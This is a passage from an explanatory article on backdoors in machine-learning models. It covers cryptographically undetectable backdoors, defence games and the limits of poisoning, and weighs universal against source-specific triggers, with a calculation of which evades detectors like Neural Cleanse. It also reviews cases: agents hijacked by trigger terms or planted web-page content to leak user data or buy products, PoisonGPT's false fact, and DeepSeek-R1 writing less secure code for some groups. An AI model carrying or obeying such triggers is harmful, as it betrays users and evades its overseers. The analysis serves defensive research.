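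Random tests would miss the backdoor whether its trigger worked on one class of traffic sign or on all of them, because genuine photographs of signs almost never contain the attacker's box. The restriction matters only when the defender has already guessed the box, and even then it gives the attacker little protection. The defender finds a universal trigger on the first stamped sign. Finding a perfectly reliable trigger for one of 43 equally common classes takes about 128 random stamped signs for a 95% chance of success, or at most 43 if the defender stamps one sign of each class.

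Random tests are much more likely to hit a trigger made of ordinary features, such as the person under an umbrella.

### Rare triggers that can reach any input

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a backdoor can be almost impossible to activate by accident and still work on every input. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company wants to sell loan applicants a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval.

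Their simplest construction splits the numbers in an input into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The backdoor activates only if the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, as that group's secret bit requires. The chance that a given input passes by accident is 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a trillion with 40 groups. But someone who knows the secret can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group, plus the sign of one more number that sets the output.

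Anyone who examines the network can read the secret, so Goldwasser and colleagues replace it with a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The network contains the check, and the backdoor activates when one part of the input is a valid signature of another part. This requires only that one-way functions exist, which is a very mild assumption in cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

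In their formal definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a classifier h and also returns a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′. With −1 and 1 as the two labels, the requirement is

h(x′) = −h(x) for every x in S

S is the set of inputs whose classification the attacker can change. It could contain only stop signs, so the definition allows source-specific triggers. The constructions, however, work on any input.

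A backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. In the black-box definition, the detector can only send the model inputs and read its answers. In the white-box definition, it also sees all the weights. The signature backdoor meets only the black-box standard, because someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check, although they still can't find an input that activates the backdoor.

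Goldwasser and colleagues reach the white-box standard for networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a secret direction in them. Finding the direction would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, such as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). To attack an input, the attacker simply adds the key:

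x′ = x + key

The same key works on every input, so this is a universal trigger. For this kind of network, an attacker can therefore hide a backdoor from every efficient detector without restricting which inputs the trigger works on. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The signature backdoor avoids this because each input needs its own signature.

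### Extensions to deeper networks

These white-box results covered only very simple networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend them to trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. They change a small part of the weights in the final layers so that a fixed, faint pattern triggers the target class, then hide the change with random noise. The pattern is meant to work on any image. On CIFAR-10 it worked more than 93% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing, across nine combinations of network and dataset, three of which used the German traffic sign dataset.

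Choudhary and colleagues prove that the backdoored model is hard to distinguish from a clean model with the same kind of noise added to its weights. They argue that a sound detector shouldn't reject the noisy clean model, since the noise doesn't change its predictions. But the proof doesn't rule out rejecting both models, which a buyer might reasonably do because honest suppliers don't normally add noise to a finished model.

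Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a more basic objection to the lattice-based construction from 2022. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't check whether someone without the key could produce equally good adversarial inputs. In the lattice-based version, someone without the key can produce even better ones than the key's owner, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power.

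Their own backdoor does give such power, but it makes the network give nearly the same output for two different inputs instead of forcing a wrong label. The attacker picks a secret vector z of ones and minus ones, then draws random first-layer weights that nearly cancel z, so adding z to any input barely changes the output. Honest random weights also have such vectors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, the backdoored and honest models differ statistically by roughly √(m/n), so when n is much larger than m, even unlimited computing power hardly helps a detector. The result requires the first layer to be random and stay fixed during training, and the later layers to neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.

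Eggen and colleagues describe an approach by Kalavasis and colleagues for backdooring language models. It converts the network into a Boolean circuit, hides the backdoor in the circuit with cryptographic obfuscation, and converts the circuit back into a network. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical.

### A game with one changed input

In all of these results, the defender has a model but no suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender one. They define defence as a game over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

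1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It has to give a different answer from f on x*, and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

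The backdoor therefore needs to change only one input. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more examples of its answers.

The random trigger makes defence possible. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, they could pick the function that outputs 1 on x*, then backdoor it by moving the 1 to a random input. Whether the function was backdoored or not, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which it was.

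Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power loses with probability proportional to d · ε, up to a constant factor and a maximum of one half. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number lies between a and b" have a VC dimension of 2.

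The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function. The defender predicts the answer on the suspicious input from a small sample of the function's answers, then repeats this many times with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the class is the interval rules. A sample of 200 answers has at most a 20% chance of including a changed one, so most samples contain only unchanged answers. By the bound in the proof, the defender wins about 97% of the time given enough repetitions.

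A rarer backdoor is easier to detect in this game, although it is harder to find with random tests. A defender running random tests has to find the trigger, but here the defender already has the input in question and only has to work out what the model would have output without the backdoor. The guarantee weakens as the VC dimension of the class grows. If the dimension is a billion, ε would have to be well below one in a billion.

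Relearning can also take far too long, so Christiano and colleagues ask which classes an efficient defender can protect if ε is small enough. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples is defendable. Small decision trees are defendable even without learning, if all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree processes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender counts them. If the trigger needed few questions in both the honest and the backdoored tree, the backdoor would also change the output for every other input with the same answers, which would be too many inputs. The trigger must therefore need many questions in at least one of the trees. This is unlikely in the honest tree. If that tree has 1,000 possible end points, at most about one random input in 1,000 needs 20 questions or more.

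If one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, general polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable. The attacker changes the circuit's output on a single input, then obfuscates the circuit so that no efficient algorithm can detect the change, even when given the trigger. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defender can protect much shallower circuits.

### What each treatment asks of a trigger

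| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender receives | A model | A model and one input |
| Inputs the attacker must be able to turn | Every input in S, by a small change | One random input, x* |
| How rare changed answers must be | Vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs | At most a share ε |
| Attacker's powers | Controls the model or the randomness of its training | Chooses any function in the class |

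A bank that reads the weights of a model with a signature backdoor can't find an input that activates the backdoor, but if a customer submits one, the bank can see that it passes the signature check.

Neither paper shows that source-specific triggers are harder to detect than universal ones. Goldwasser and colleagues hide triggers that work on every input. Christiano and colleagues allow a much narrower trigger than TaCT's, a single complete input, but it must be chosen at random. A TaCT attacker chooses both the box and the source class, so the guarantees for the defender don't apply.

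### Why poisoned networks are different

An attacker who poisons data can't write a signature check into the weights or choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would probably not meet their definition, because existing filters can find traces of it. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well only during training, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuit. Training also rarely changes a model's behavior on only one input. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a trigger planted on one kind of sign also worked on many other kinds.

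In the model of *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a learning problem's vulnerability to poisoning depends on its memorization capacity, which is roughly how many unusual examples a learner can fit with arbitrary labels without getting ordinary ones wrong.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that the cryptographic advantage disappears if information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training data. If training on labelled examples plants the backdoor, the finished model has learned to tell triggered inputs from others. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that tells them apart equally well. Poisoning therefore can't plant a trigger condition that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

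Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One trigger condition depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Another condition combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

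A second experiment used composite triggers, which required up to ten strings to appear together. The attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples, however many strings the trigger required. But this assumes that the defender already has correctly labelled triggered inputs, which are usually hard to get. Kaneko also tried getting them from the backdoored model itself, with a program that searches for likely triggers. With one or two strings, the defender needed no extra examples. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Requiring more strings made the trigger harder to find, but by much less than the number of possible sets of strings would suggest.

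The theorem also doesn't cover several restricted attacks. It requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. *CASSOCK* and the attacks by Qi and colleagues break this condition by training on a weaker trigger than the one they use later. Lin and colleagues' composite attack adds a term to the training loss that depends on the chosen classes, so information about the trigger doesn't enter through the labels alone. Being outside the theorem's scope doesn't make these backdoors cryptographically hard to find, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that produces a backdoor that is.

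## Threat models and reported cases that show who needs a universal trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues' definition includes a set S of inputs whose classification the attacker can change, but the mathematics doesn't fix how large S has to be. That depends on what the attacker controls when the backdoor is used. The person who uses it may not be the person who planted it, since someone else might buy the trigger, reconstruct it or learn of it from a leak (Matsuoka, 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*).

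### What the attacker controls at the moment of attack

A dishonest administrator who wants a face recognition system to identify him as the CEO presents his own face, so the input always belongs to the right source class. A trigger that works only on him is enough for him unless he wants to lend it to an accomplice, and it keeps colleagues from activating the backdoor by accident.

An attacker who wants cars to misread a particular stop sign needs only a trigger that works on stop signs, because the sign will stay a stop sign. The trigger wouldn't work if the attacker later chose a different kind of sign. A universal trigger would, but if other people put similar stickers on signs, cars would also misread signs the attacker never touched, and somebody might investigate.

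A supplier who sells the use of a trigger has less control over the inputs, because they come from customers. The company that sells loan approvals in Goldwasser and colleagues' example could still restrict its trigger to the class "refuse" without making it less useful, because the model has only two labels and every applicant who needs help belongs to that class.

When an attacker sells access through a face scanner, each customer may be a separate class. With a source-specific trigger, the seller would have to know all the customers before training and include their pictures in the training data, whereas a universal trigger also works for customers who turn up later. A composite trigger, such as sunglasses with a red scarf, might also suit the seller if it works on anyone who wears both.

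However, a trigger shared with many customers is hard to keep secret. Matsuoka warns that a leaked trigger becomes a vulnerability in every copy of the model. A universal trigger is also the most useful kind to whoever finds it, because a source-specific trigger works only on inputs from the right class.

A jailbreak backdoor that works on only one topic may suit somebody with a single purpose, but it is nearly useless to a user who wants a chatbot to answer any forbidden request and doesn't yet know what they will ask. That user needs a universal trigger if they use a backdoor, but they may not need a backdoor at all. ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a threat summary from France's national cybersecurity agency, reports that services selling ready-made jailbreaks appeared on criminal forums in 2024. It also describes chatbots without safeguards, such as WormGPT,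 that sell for around a hundred dollars a month.

A secret mark is useless to an attacker who relies on victims' own inputs, even if it works on every input, because victims won't add it. The trigger has to occur in victims' normal use, like the conversation length in Wen and colleagues' experiments. A narrow condition can help the attacker choose victims. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal, an attack in which three language models were fine-tuned to respond to ordinary terms from medicine, education and streaming. When a user's request contained these trigger terms, the model retrieved stored information about the user and sent it to the attacker's server.

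Back-Reveal also shows how an attacker can reach more users by combining many narrow triggers. It used 50 trigger patterns for each subject area, so a user who didn't mention one set of terms might still mention another. But each pattern took 2,500 training samples, or 125,000 per subject area. A model supplier could add that many much more easily than someone who slips a few documents into a public dataset.

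Some attackers control part of the input but not the rest. In BadAgent, another attack that Matsuoka describes, a trigger hidden in a web page made an agent click a malicious button or buy a product of the attacker's choice. The attacker wrote the page but couldn't choose what the user had asked the agent to do, so the trigger had to work for whatever tasks brought agents to the page. The problem is worse for an attacker who emails one trigger to thousands of agents, because those agents will be working on very different tasks.

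### A break-even example

The following illustrative calculation combines results from separate experiments by Tang and colleagues on German traffic signs. Here, an attack succeeds if the model passes inspection and the trigger then works. Let q be the chance that the attacker can present an input from the source class.

With attack images from ten classes, an ordinary trigger worked on 95.8% of all stamped signs. Neural Cleanse caught 95% of ordinary backdoors. A TaCT trigger worked on 97.0% of its source class, and Neural Cleanse caught 6.5% of TaCT models. The chances of success are therefore

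universal: 0.958 × (1 − 0.95) ≈ 0.048

restricted: q × 0.97 × (1 − 0.065) ≈ 0.91q

The restricted trigger does better once q exceeds 0.048/0.91, or about 5%. The administrator and the person with the sticker have a q close to 100%, so the restricted trigger is better for them against this detector.

Now suppose the owner uses a detector that catches 95% of both kinds of attack, as SCAn did in Tang and colleagues' tests. The universal trigger still succeeds 4.8% of the time, and the restricted one succeeds 0.97 × 0.05 × q of the time, which is at most 4.9%. Restricting the trigger therefore gains the attacker almost nothing even when q is 100%, and it reduces the success rate when q is noticeably lower. The same is true if the owner runs no detector, because equal detection rates cancel out.

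| Chance of an eligible input (q) | Universal, either detector | Restricted, Neural Cleanse | Restricted, equal detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% | 90.7% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 2.3% (one random sign out of 43 kinds) | 4.8% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The break-even point of 5% is uncertain because the two detection figures come from different thresholds. The 95% was measured at a threshold that also flagged 9.4% of harmless cases, and the 6.5% at Neural Cleanse's standard threshold. Using the first threshold for both would probably change little. Neural Cleanse was hardly better than chance on TaCT, so at that threshold it might catch about 10% of TaCT models, which would raise the break-even point to 5.5%. Using the standard threshold for both could change the result more. If Neural Cleanse caught only 80% of universal backdoors at that threshold,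 for example, the break-even point would rise to about 21%.

The 6.5% figure also includes only correctly flagged labels, so an owner who rejected every model with any flag would reject more than 6.5% of TaCT models.

The calculation also ignores leakage, meaning false triggers on signs outside the source class. The 97.0% comes from the version of TaCT with the fewest cover samples, which had a false trigger rate of 12.1%. If all of those signs received the target label, the "restricted" trigger would succeed on about 11% of signs it wasn't meant for, after allowing for detection. That is more than the universal trigger's 4.8%, so a badly confined trigger could beat a universal one even when q is zero. With more cover samples, the false trigger rate fell to 4.7%, and much of that was probably ordinary error, so this effect would nearly disappear. (Tang and colleagues measured the 6.5% detection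 rate on models with the larger number of cover samples.)

Repeated attempts favour the restricted trigger, because the owner inspects the model once but the attacker may try many times. Suppose a mark on a car's camera puts the trigger on every sign the car passes, and all 43 kinds of sign are equally common. The chance that a TaCT trigger has worked at least once after n signs is

0.935 × [1 − (1 − 0.97/43)ⁿ]

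This chance is 2.1% after one sign, 6.2% after three and 84% after a hundred. The universal trigger almost always works on the first sign if the model has passed inspection, but its overall chance never rises above 5% because Neural Cleanse catches 95% of the models. An attacker who can wait for the right input can therefore accept a very small q, as long as the detector misses restricted triggers and nobody notices the mark in the meantime.

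### Practical costs of a source-specific attack

An attacker who plants a universal trigger needs to know only the label they want. A source-specific attack also requires knowing how the victim's model divides its inputs into classes. One sign classifier might have a class for each speed limit, while another groups all speed limits into one class. The attacker in Tang and colleagues' threat model knows the model's architecture and training settings but can't see data from sources they don't control, so they may have to guess some of the classes. The owner might also merge or split classes when retraining. A supplier doesn't have this difficulty because it trains the model.

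If the company has never photographed an outsider and the training data contain no correctly labelled pictures of them, the network can learn that the outsider's face belongs to the CEO. The attack might still work, but it would also take effect whenever the outsider walked past a camera without the trigger.

TaCT needs few cover samples (1% of the data or less in the traffic-sign tests), but the attacker must have access to suitable pictures. An employee who controls only his own staff photographs can't supply the cover samples, which would be pictures of colleagues wearing the trigger. So although a restricted trigger may work as well as a universal one for an insider during the attack, he may be unable to plant it.

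The attack can also fail if the input no longer falls within the source class. According to a survey by Abbasi and colleagues, physical triggers such as sunglasses and stickers are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. With a source-specific trigger, the model must also recognise the object underneath. If a camera captured a sticker clearly in 90% of frames and the sign under it clearly in 90%, and the failures were independent, it would capture both clearly in only 81%.

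A bad view of the sign might even help a universal trigger. Ordinary triggers worked on nearly all of Tang and colleagues' images that belonged to no class. A TaCT trigger should do worse on such images because it needs the features of its source class. Mud on a stop sign could therefore block the restricted attack but not the universal one. A trigger tied to a topic has a similar weakness, because a conversation can change topic.

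### How few cases are public

Very few cases have been reported, and none of those below is a confirmed attack in which someone trained a hidden trigger into a released model. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. ANSSI wrote in February 2026 that it had not yet received any reports of an attacker manipulating a generative model's training data. It still considers such manipulation a risk, and says an attacker could also add a backdoor while integrating a model into a larger system.

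Matsuoka's review covers language-model agents and ANSSI's covers only generative AI, so neither is evidence about face recognisers or traffic-sign classifiers, the subject of much of the research on restricted triggers.

The lack of cases is also hard to interpret. A good backdoor is difficult to notice, and a single misread sign looks like an ordinary error. On the other hand, attackers may simply have had easier options. Matsuoka lists several real incidents in which they got malicious instructions or code onto people's machines without training anything:

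- In July 2025, an attacker added an instruction to delete files and cloud resources to an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant. It never ran, because of a syntax error.
- In August 2025, malware in the Nx software package tried to use coding agents already installed on victims' computers to search for sensitive files.
- In May 2026, malware in about 323 software packages changed the settings of coding agents so that its own code would run again at startup.

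Ordinary malware can have a narrow condition too. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through software packages in November 2025, contained code to destroy a user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. A programmer can write such a condition directly, without cover samples or any risk that a neural network learns the wrong rule.

Government agencies have nevertheless studied the threat. IARPA, which ran the TrojAI competition, published a report in late January 2026 focusing on backdoors in trained models, according to Resilience Media (2026).

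### PoisonGPT

In the best-known public demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME (rank-one model editing), which edits the weights directly, so they needed no poisoned training data. When asked who first landed on the moon, the edited model was supposed to answer Yuri Gagarin.

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, under the name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" in EleutherAI. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned users that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but didn't disclose that the model contained false information. Hugging Face disabled the page after the two publicly admitted what they had done.

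PoisonGPT is an example of an attack that relies on victims' own inputs. The trigger is the subject of a question, so a student can set it off without knowing it exists. A universal trigger would defeat the purpose, because users would notice if the model named Gagarin in answer to every question. The drawback for the attacker is that the model misleads only people who ask about that subject.

Huynh and Hardouin write that the edited model's other answers stay accurate, but they provide little evidence for this. They compared the edited model with the original on one benchmark, ToxiGen, where accuracy differed by 0.1%. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, so a model could have many wrong facts about space travel and still do well on it. They don't report how often the false answer appears when the moon question is reworded, or how often related questions, such as who first orbited the Earth,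 trigger it by mistake. Their company was also about to launch a tool for proving where a model comes from, so it stood to gain from the alarm. The demonstration shows that somebody could publish a tampered model under a misleading name, but not that any attacker had done so.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a more ambiguous case. CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the model itself instead of using DeepSeek's app, so no outside filter could affect the results.

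The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied only the phrase describing who the code was for. This phrase was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Without any such phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this 8.2-percentage-point rise an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%.

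Chance could explain part of that gap. The researchers tried 121 phrases and sent each task five times per phrase. That gave 250 answers per phrase, so the 27.2% has a margin of error of at least five points either way. With so many phrases, a few would look bad by luck. Another language model scored the answers, and it agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of the 85 answers checked. However, CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement all led to significantly less secure code, which would be an odd pattern for chance alone to produce. A smaller model trained on R1's answers showed much the same pattern.

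Even if the Tibet phrase's effect on DeepSeek-R1 is real, it would make a poor backdoor. Wang and Mannby's planted backdoor produced vulnerable code in nearly every attempt when its condition held and in none when it didn't. The Tibet phrase added about one vulnerable answer in every twelve, and the rate was already high without it, so an attacker who relied on the phrase would usually gain nothing.

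CrowdStrike found no evidence that anyone had planted the behaviour, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Its tentative explanation is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had found in models they trained on insecure code. Training DeepSeek's model to follow the Chinese government's political line might have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that association might have affected its code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to test this.

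The political training is easier to see. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the answer in detail. Booz Allen Hamilton's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) used the same kind of prompt with 27 phrases in two languages. The Chinese models it tested consistently refused tasks on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but did identical tasks about Russia. The condition can also be a language. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

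Like a restricted backdoor, these refusals depend on narrow conditions, but they are probably the developer's policy. They are also much less dangerous than a hidden flaw, because a programmer can respond to a refusal by using another model but may install insecure code without noticing.
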